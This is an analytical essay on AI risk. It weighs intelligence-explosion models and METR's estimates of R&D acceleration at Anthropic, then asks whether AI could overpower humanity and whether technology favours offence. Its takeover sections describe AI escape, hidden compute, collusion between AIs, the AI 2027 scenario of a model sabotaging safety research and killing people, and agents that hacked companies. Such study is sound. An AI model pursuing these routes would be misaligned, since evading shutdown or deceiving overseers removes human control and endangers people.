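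Once AI does most of the research, optimisation power rises with the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, an AI that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, which produces exponential growth, like compound interest. For an explosion, either recalcitrance has to fall or optimisation power has to rise faster than intelligence.

One of Bostrom's example curves for AI capability reaches infinity after 18 months. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* defends him against readers who took this literally. Bostrom described his equations as "intended for illustration only" and noted that physical limits would flatten the curve. His reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, meaning that AI would be easy to improve, look weaker now. He thought a new AI might improve suddenly by reading the whole internet or by moving to far more computers. Either would help only once,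 and companies have already trained their models on much of the public internet and filled enormous data centres with chips.

### When AI does the research

A model that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 to describe innovation in general shows more precisely what an explosion requires. Applied to AI, it can take this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × S^k

A is AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and S is research effort. The number b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as AI improves, and k measures the returns to effort. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress if k is 1, but raises it by only about 41 per cent if k is 0.5.

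While people do the research, research effort S grows only as fast as companies can hire researchers. If AI does the research, S rises with capability A. In the simplest case S equals A, so the equation becomes dA/dt = A^(1+k−b). Dividing by A gives the growth rate, A^(k−b). If k is larger than b, this rate rises as the AI improves, so each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. If b is larger, each doubling takes longer.

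The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make the AI about a thousand times as capable.

| k − b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times | 3.5 years | 20 years |

In the top row, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 7.7 years. That can't happen in reality, but it shows why people call this kind of growth an explosion. In the bottom row, progress slows, though a thousandfold improvement in 20 years would still be extraordinary for most technologies.

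The equation leaves out computing power and experiments. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person still has to wait for a month-long training run to finish, and a thousand such AIs may need the same chips. As these shortages got worse, k would fall, so growth could start in the top row and end in the bottom one. The equation also treats capability as a single number, although an AI can be excellent at mathematics and poor at choosing which experiment to run.

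### Thorstad's objections

Good had no doubt that his ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers made the argument more explicit in 2010. The argument relies on the assumption that a more intelligent designer can always produce a proportionally more intelligent machine. If every AI designed a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor would be over a hundred times as intelligent as the first AI. But if each percentage gain were nine-tenths as large as the one before, no successor would ever be more than about 2.7 times as intelligent as the first AI.

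Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough support for assuming that gains in AI capabilities would continue. He thinks the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people is extraordinary and so needs strong evidence. He also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

One argument against an explosion is that good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace came to require about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. People who expect an explosion can accept this, because in the equation it means only that b is greater than zero, and a slowdown requires b to be greater than k. Progress in chips would have needed no extra people if the chips could have done the research. According to InfoCom, Hinton and his co-authors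 think full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, because the part of a process that stays slow limits how much it helps to speed up the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened at Anthropic, where Claude produced so much code that human review became the bottleneck. AI may learn to do the reviewing too, but then something else will be the slowest part. Whether growth stalls depends on whether the last bottleneck is one AI can remove, such as a shortage of reviewers, or one it can't, such as the time it takes to build a power station.

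Whether progress looks steady or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. This weakens the further objection that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Each extra 400 points on the usual chess scale multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. There is no agreed scale for general intelligence, so it is difficult to say whether its growth is speeding up.

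Before Thorstad wrote, Yudkowsky had made a more positive case for an intelligence explosion in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He thought the central question was how much further an AI could improve by reinvesting its intelligence in making itself smarter. He saw human evolution as a sign that the returns could be large, since our ancestors' brains kept improving without any obvious sign that each step was much harder than the last. But evolution had barely begun to select for abstract reasoning, so it may have found only the easy improvements.

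The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers a newer argument, which Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes at length. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has improved quickly, because in both an AI can check its results and practise thousands of times. He also estimates that an automated researcher, working ten times as fast as a person and never sleeping, would do about 50 times as much work in a week. The comparison with mathematics is weakest on the compute needed to check results. Checking a proof takes little, but finding out whether a new training method works on the largest models requires training a large model.

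Thorstad is right that the original arguments assumed the growth they needed to prove. But his objections don't show that b is larger than k, and the two sides can't settle that question by argument alone.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how quickly AI capabilities could grow in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would speed up without any growth in human labour or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms may directly make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable and so more useful in research.

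For example, suppose that making algorithms 1 per cent better directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.5 per cent. It also makes AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of extra capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5 per cent, which adds another 0.4. The total is 0.9 per cent, less than the 1 per cent improvement in algorithms, so growth slows. If AI became more useful to researchers, so that each 1 per cent of extra capability raised the rate of discovery by 0.7 per cent, the total would be 1.06 per cent and growth would speed up without further help. The total exceeds 1 per cent exactly when k exceeds b.

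Cunningham and colleagues apply this to real AI using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a model ten points better would make research about 2.4 times as productive, but self-sustaining acceleration would require an increase to about four times.

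They call the estimate rough but see ample evidence that the effect has been getting stronger. They also warn that the feedback could be strong for "narrow" skills, such as making training code run faster, but weak for "broad" skills that matter in the rest of the economy. An explosion in narrow skills might do little to help an AI take over, unless they included hacking.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam also concludes that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. He calculates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger, compared with only about 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' numbers. These estimates were made in the same month and differ so much that neither is precise enough to rule out an explosion within a few years.

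Naam argued that AI could still automate only short pieces of research, that each further gain would need exponentially more computing power and money, and that progress had not yet sped up. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has sped up, but that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Progress can speed up despite these falling returns as long as companies keep spending more.

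### How long AI can work alone

METR measures an AI model by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Time horizons doubled about every seven months for several years. After METR revised its tests in January 2026, the trend since 2024 looked much faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the change, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

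A 50 per cent success rate is low for leaving an AI unsupervised. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's 50 per cent time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon fell to 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The longer estimate was also imprecise because METR had few long tasks, and METR thought its upper limit of over 20 hours was probably noise. Claude Mythos Preview later reached "at least" 16 hours, a figure Anthropic cites in its own account of AI building itself. This was close to the longest horizon METR could measure, and since then the tests have been too short to show whether the trend is still accelerating.

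Longer horizons also don't measure how much AI speeds up researchers. An AI might complete a two-day task that nobody needed, or spend ten minutes giving a scientist an idea that saves her a month. The Decoder describes an experiment that would measure the speedup by having the same researchers work with and without AI, and reports that METR considers it hard to organise but extremely informative.

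### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Most figures on how much AI speeds up AI research come from the companies doing that research. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said that by August 2026 its systems were completing 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. This share does not measure how much faster the research is progressing. If AI took over the easiest quarter of the tasks, research might speed up very little.

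In its public risk report that month, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR later said that the public report understated what was happening. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

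The closest thing to an independent measurement came out on 5 November, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the figure was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published 1.7 in the technical card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

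METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that estimate suggests it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

The headline figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. It may fall because Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which is easier than moving ahead of them. The period METR used for comparison may also have been unusually slow.

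Few outsiders can check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the details would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but withholding the details leaves the public relying on METR's judgement of data that Anthropic supplied. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate isn't fully independent either, because METR employs Cunningham and one of his co-authors.

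Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its strongest internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were sincere, the overall speed-up could be much smaller. If AI made half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

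METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

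METR's findings count against Naam's claim that progress had not sped up, though he had no access to the unreleased models. They don't show that an explosion has begun. A tool that doubled every researcher's output would double the pace of progress once, and the pace would then stay constant until somebody built a better tool. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction using a number like the reproduction number for infections. If each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI, the number is above 1 and growth is self-sustaining. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration.

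### Forecasts and how to test them

After METR's report, thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full self-improvement less than a year away. He added that the report had surprised METR's own team, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a company target, not a neutral forecast. The *AI 2027* co-authors' median estimates for the arrival of strong AGI range from 2030 to 2035, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it later still, if at all.

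These dates refer to different events. AI could automate AI research in 2028 without setting off an intelligence explosion, and an AI that improved very quickly at writing training code might still be bad at running a factory. The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible: progress stalls, people stay in charge while AI keeps making them more productive, or AI improves itself without them. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely and believes it is currently on the second path.

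Even the sceptics expect AI to improve quickly. Naam expects "incredibly rapid" progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but without a sudden leap. Noahpinion argues that at the present rate AI will surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years, whether or not this counts as an explosion. Without a sudden leap, a takeover would still be possible, but people would have more chances to learn from smaller failures first.

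Researchers could best distinguish the fast view from the slow one by holding a company's staff and computing power fixed and seeing whether each gain still came sooner than the last, but no company is likely to agree to that. A more practical test would be to repeat METR's assessment in late 2027 and adjust for any extra chips and staff. If AI is speeding up its own progress enough, the pace should by then be well above twice the old rate and still rising. If ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI is getting better at finding them, the pace should have levelled off or fallen. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold could give an earlier indication, because for the fast view to hold, the gain in research productivity from each point of capability would have to rise from about 9 per cent to more than 15 per cent.

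## Could a superintelligence overpower humanity?

However quickly AI improves, it will start out on computers that people own, using electricity that people supply. To take over from there, a superintelligence would need at least four things:

- a way to keep running when its makers want to switch it off or retrain it
- money and computing power that its makers can't take away
- hands, human or robotic, because somebody has to repair power stations and replace worn-out chips
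- a way to stop resistance, whether by force, by deception or by becoming too useful to give up

An AI could take over without killing everyone. If it could make people obey, it could use their labor, as a dictator does. An AI that wanted to do without people would first have to replace them in every job that keeps its computers running. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, therefore thinks a misaligned AI might move against humans as early as 2030, but only after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

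### Strength in numbers

The superintelligence Bostrom describes would overpower humanity mainly by outthinking it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AI no cleverer than people could also do so if there were enough copies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he compares the copies to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

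His numbers reflect how much more computing power it takes to train an AI than to run it. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, which is a little over 300 million years, or about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to fit more copies on each one.

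Both inputs are guesses. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, there would be 3 million copies instead of 300 million. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, expects that the computers used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. That is equivalent to at least tens of millions of people, though he adds that the physical world may not respond any faster.

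Karnofsky deliberately assumes that the copies want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate. Without that assumption, the number of copies matters much less, because hundreds of millions of them with different goals wouldn't act as a single force.

### Whether people could switch it off

The copies would run in data centres, which people can unplug, and Karnofsky acknowledges that this would make a takeover harder. If everyone realised what was happening, he says, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AI would therefore need somewhere safe to operate. It might persuade or pay people to rent property for it, deceive a company about what its own servers were doing, or make a deal with a government. He thinks a modest amount of safe property could house a huge number of AI systems.

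His own figures make that doubtful. One of the best AI chips of the mid-2020s can do very roughly 10^15 calculations a second, enough to run ten of the copies he describes. Running 300 million copies would take about 30 million chips and roughly as much electricity as Britain uses, which nobody could hide. A secret site with 10,000 chips could run about 100,000 copies, which might do great damage but would not outnumber humanity. More efficient AI would need fewer chips, but until then a large population of copies would depend on people choosing to leave the big data centres on.

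Humans might well choose to shut down the data centres running a superintelligence, but this would also shut down any businesses and hospitals that had come to depend on them, and someone would need the authority to give the order. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, treats the ability to halt dangerous AI activities as something governments still have to build.

Keeping human-level AI scarce would not remove the risk of takeover. Karnofsky borrows Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere". If most of the world's computers were doing something else, a single escaped AI could rent or hack some of them and multiply with little competition.

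### The race ending of AI 2027

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed story about an AI that nobody switches off. In September 2027, the American company OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Its training mostly rewarded success at tasks, so it wants to continue its research and gain influence, and it cares about people roughly as much as people care about insects. It doesn't try to escape, because it expects OpenBrain to keep giving it more responsibility.

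When OpenBrain's researchers add random noise to Agent-4's workings, it gets better at some safety research, which suggests it had been using part of its intelligence to sabotage the work. They want to stop using it until they know more. But a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind, and a committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it.

Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 gives officials such good advice that they can hardly imagine working without it. By December 2027 it could perhaps attempt a coup, but people might still manage to shut it down, so it sticks almost entirely to ordinary politics. In 2028 it makes a secret bargain with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. Each AI warns its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments respond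 by creating special economic zones where AI directs factory construction, and by the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month.

In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which a new AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. People believe it will look after both countries, but it will actually carry out the bargain between the two AIs. For a while most people live in luxury without working. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides people are in the way of its factories and kills them with biological weapons and drones.

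In AI 2027, people hand over the computers, the money, the factories and finally the weapons. Kokotajlo, Alexander and their co-authors aren't sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into whatever it wanted, so Agent-5 relies on ordinary lobbying, done extremely well. This makes each step easier to believe, but it also gives people a few months to change their minds, from Agent-4's arrival in September 2027 until the end of that year, when they probably lose their last real chance of staying in control. Two more votes against Agent-4 would have stopped it, and in the scenario's other ending OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. The co-authors compare predicting such an AI's actions to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

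### Defenders with advanced technology

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes the last part of the story. He objects that the leading AI acquires almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay much the same, even though medicine in the story has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted the essay and answered it point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

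Buterin thinks a pathogen attack would be far from certain to work. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter, telling people as soon as they were infected could cut it to a third of that, and a simple boost to the immune system could reduce it by another third. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, so with these defences they would infect fewer than one on average and the outbreak would die out. Constant monitoring for unfamiliar genetic material would also make it hard for any pathogen to spread unnoticed.

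He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If software developers have AI as good as the attackers', they can find the flaws in a program before releasing it. People could also have a personal AI that warns them when another AI is manipulating them. None of these defences has to be perfect, because an AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose from an attack that only partly succeeds.

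Buterin says that his defences would work only if Consensus-1 didn't run them all, couldn't hack them all at once and hadn't convinced people that they were unnecessary. Kokotajlo replies that these conditions fail in the story. By 2028 the leading companies have bought, joined or crushed their competitors, so their misaligned AIs do nearly all the inventing. They could fund every defensive project except the ones that would stop them. Resisting hackers wouldn't be enough either, because France might keep its power grid running and still lose to an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

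Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, thinks people could catch an AI that was holding back. They could ask it for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts write their own list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubts that the company's staff would agree on what the omission meant, because honest advisers also leave things out.

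Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, and that slower progress would leave more time to build defences. The remaining disagreement is mostly about power, not medicine or software. Buterin's defences are plausible if somebody other than the misaligned AI can build them, but he has not shown that anybody in the *AI 2027* world could.

### Whether rival AIs would check one another

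More competition might provide such an actor. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a scenario in which two other American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain, a gap that looked realistic at the start of 2026.

Having several companies helps most if they make different mistakes. If each of three companies has an independent 30 per cent chance of building a trustworthy AI, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If they all use the same method and it either works or fails for everyone, the chance is only 30 per cent. Real companies train their models in similar ways on similar data. Kokotajlo also expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months, which could be too long in a fast race. A law-abiding AI would also have to defend people without breaking into other people's computers,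 while its opponent could use any computer it managed to hack.

If every superintelligence were misaligned, they might fight one another or cooperate against people. Karnofsky thinks a balance of power between companies wouldn't help if their AIs were willing to work together. Lukas Finnveden, who also co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, expects them to be willing and able to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asks why an AI would side with other AIs instead of people. One informer could expose the plot, and people can use courts and contracts to make their promises believable, whereas the plotters would have to trust AIs they know to be liars.

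A rough calculation shows how much people might have to offer an AI. Suppose three AIs would share everything equally after a coup that had a 60 per cent chance of success. Each could expect 20 per cent of the future's resources. If an AI thought people had an 80 per cent chance of keeping their word, an offer of 25 per cent from them would be worth the same to it. An AI with modest wants would accept much less. Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer a large share, and thinks they might be unable to tell which AI was lying if each accused the others. A commenter in the same discussion adds that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence once it no longer needed them.

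The attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence against relying on informers, since none of the agents alerted a human. But most of them were copies of one model, and nobody had offered them anything for reporting the others. AIs from competing companies might behave differently, especially if developers gave them a safe and well-known way to report one another.

### RAND's study of extinction

In a 2025 study, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do so. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use three known dangers. They did not estimate how likely an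 AI was to try.

| Route | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even with all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads | People are too numerous and too widely spread, and some farmland would escape the fallout |
| Pathogens | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to reach them in another way |
| Changing the climate | Not with carbon dioxide, but possibly with much stronger greenhouse gases | The AI would have to organise production on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it |

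The team set a very high bar by considering only human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disaster far short of extinction would still count as civilisational devastation in Bostrom's sense.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as an objective, controlled the physical systems that create the danger, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept going after society collapsed. But they found it plausible that someone could build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps by accident. They couldn't rule out two of the three routes to extinction, so they kept only a weak form of their hypothesis.

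Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI would not have to kill everyone quickly once people had permanently lost control. It adds that past genocides show that a ruler with enough control doesn't need advanced technology. This is a good reply if the AI takes over before it starts killing people. The obstacles RAND describes matter more if the AI attacks while people are still in charge, because the survivors could fight back and the attack might destroy the power stations and factories the AI depended on.

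### What evaluations measure

Nobody can safely test a whole takeover, so researchers test some of the skills it would require. The gap between these tests and a real takeover is wide:

| Need | What researchers can test | What remains undemonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving outside its makers' control | Parts of self-replication, such as obtaining a server or copying a model's files | Staying hidden for months while people search for it |
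| Money and computing power | Small online tasks that earn or save money | Paying for a large population of copies |
| Breaking into other systems | Attacks on simulated company networks | Beating alert defenders in many organisations at once |
| Human help | Changes in people's opinions or choices after a conversation | Keeping accomplices loyal and quiet for months |
| Running industry without people | Very little | Maintaining mines, power stations and chip factories |

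An AI that can pass each part of a test separately may not be able to do them all in a row. If it succeeds at each of five steps in 80 per cent of attempts, it will complete all five only about a third of the time. Thousands of copies could keep trying, and one success might be enough. But a failed attempt in the real world can alert people, whereas in a test the model usually starts again.

Simulated networks can also be easier to break into than real ones, because they often have no staff watching for intruders. But the incidents of 2026 show that agents can break into real companies without anyone asking them to. The Hugging Face attack showed that hundreds of agents could coordinate, which Karnofsky had only assumed. Still, those agents were running in OpenAI's own test, and they rarely tried to hide from people. A takeover would require AI that could escape its developer's control, hide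 from people, and stay free after they noticed it.

Control of industry is the largest gap. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy could double in about a year without trading with people, and faster with trade. *AI 2027* points out that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory assembles parts made in other factories from materials mined elsewhere, so it is far from being able to reproduce itself.

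Even if robot production started at a million a month and doubled every year, it would take between eight and nine years to match the world's working-age population, assuming each robot did the work of one person. A superintelligence could manage with fewer, since it wouldn't need to grow food or run schools, and its robots could work all night. But it would still need chips, and in the scenario, one Taiwanese company makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips. If the AI lost those factories in a war, or the engineers who run them in a plague, it would depend on chips it couldn't replace.

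## Does technological progress favour destruction over protection?

An AI that wanted to replace humanity would have to keep mines and chip factories running. People who only want to destroy need much less, and if Bostrom is right, technological progress will eventually give them the means. A lot depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to do harm with a technology compared with how hard it is to prevent that harm.

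### Friendly, stable and fragile worlds

Nielsen calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis the "friendly world hypothesis". It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain abilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if states get no better at policing or cooperation. Many possibilities lie between the two hypotheses. For most of his life Nielsen assumed the world was friendly, so he thought society should pursue science aggressively and ban only obviously harmful products, such as leaded petrol. That policy could fail in a vulnerable world, because the research behind a harmful product would already be public by the time anyone saw the product.

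The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he notes that people often warn that guns, germs and hacking let smaller and smaller groups do more and more damage, but he has not seen a data series that shows this for any of them. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the deadliness of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But Sandberg also found that nuclear weapons were about as deadly per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and he found no strong trend in the damage that small groups do.

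Deadliness per dollar may not be the right measure, because it ignores how many people are needed to use the weapons. A thousand rifles, for example, need a thousand gunmen. A thief who steals a bomb also doesn't pay what it cost to develop. Technology has also given individuals new ways to kill. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner deliberately crashed it, killing the 149 other people on board. But an arsonist in an ancient city might have killed more, so Hanson's request for data is fair.

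Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that even technological revolutions have seldom changed the balance between offence and defence. The share of humanity killed in war each year fluctuated between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords to bombers. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome fell about a millionfold without any noticeable effect on biological attacks.

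Tabarrok's explanation is that most attackers also have something to defend. Invaders have to hold the land they take, and hackers have to secure their own computers. In a later post, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, he adds that defenders adjust their spending. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any countermeasure that cost less than the ship.

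Deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance, because they also depend on how often states choose to fight. Ben Stewart, replying to Tabarrok, points out that castles favoured defenders until cannons could knock them down, and that machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders again in the First World War. Wei Dai makes the more damaging objection that someone who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon isn't defending anything, so Tabarrok's explanation works for states and criminals but not for Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Adjusting also takes time, and humanity can't learn from extinction as a navy can learn from losing one carrier.

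Civilisation might also collapse without anyone attacking it. Manheim proposes in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that if technological development continues indefinitely, society will become so fragile that a shock large enough to bring it down is almost certain. In terms of Bostrom's urn, the combined effect of many white and grey balls could destroy civilisation even if no one ever drew a black one.

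One of his examples is the farm, which once depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals. If one of these failed, the farm could borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may depend on satellites, specialised chips and distant servers. Suppose that a system needs all its parts and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. The chance that the system fails that year is about 10 per cent if it has ten parts and 63 per cent if it has a hundred.

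Backups help only if they don't share a weakness. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Companies have too little incentive to prevent such shared weaknesses, since a company that fails loses only its own business while others suffer the rest of the damage. Manheim also thinks that preventing small failures can make a large one worse, because people build more complicated systems before anything goes wrong.

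Manheim's hypothesis requires that at least one critical system keep giving up resilience for efficiency, that people be unable to return to simpler methods, and that failures spread or happen together. He says the risk is probably not critical yet, and admits that computer networks are an exception because engineers designed them to survive faults. The Covid-19 pandemic disrupted supply chains worldwide, but food and electricity supplies continued in most places. Fragility is therefore a plausible fifth kind of vulnerability, but there is little evidence that it grows without limit. Better policing wouldn't reduce it, because fragile systems can fail without anyone intending harm.

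### What past survival shows

People have invented many things without destroying civilisation, which seems to favour the friendly world hypothesis. One objection is that if an invention had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be left to notice. If civilisations on a thousand planets invented nuclear weapons and 900 of them wiped themselves out, the other hundred would each look back on an unbroken record of survival, as we do, and might conclude that nuclear weapons are fairly safe.

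This objection is strong for extinction but weak for smaller disasters. If a technology had killed 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the survivors would know about it. The lack of any such disaster is therefore evidence about the technologies people have had so far, but much weaker evidence about technologies they haven't invented.

Few people have ever been able to do the worst damage, which also limits what we can learn from their restraint. In another reply to Tabarrok, the writer gwern notes that weapons designers have thought of bombs far more destructive than any that exist, but that perhaps fewer than ten governments have been able to choose whether to pursue them. Even if each of ten governments had an independent 26 per cent chance of building such a bomb, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none did.

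A related argument is that anything both easy to produce and disastrous would already have occurred in nature. Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* imagines "ice-nine", a form of ice that freezes any water it touches. If ice-nine could form easily, it would presumably have formed by chance long ago and frozen the oceans. Nielsen thinks this is reasonable up to a point. But there are so many possible arrangements of molecules that only a minute fraction can arise by chance, even over billions of years, whereas someone who understands chemistry can look for the dangerous ones directly.

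He illustrates this with an imaginary planet where the air is carbon dioxide and the sand is magnesium with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Then a chemist works out that a little oxygen and an intense spark would set the sand alight. Burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so the fire would spread across the planet. Before this discovery, the inhabitants had good reason to think their world was safe.

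### What happens when both sides try harder

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that if attackers and defenders both double their efforts, the result can favour either side, depending on how much effort they were already making.

Their example is the search for software flaws. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it first. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. If the attacker makes A units of effort and the defender D, neither more than N, the attacker can expect to end up with this many usable flaws:

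A × (1 − D/N)

The first part is how many flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the share that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
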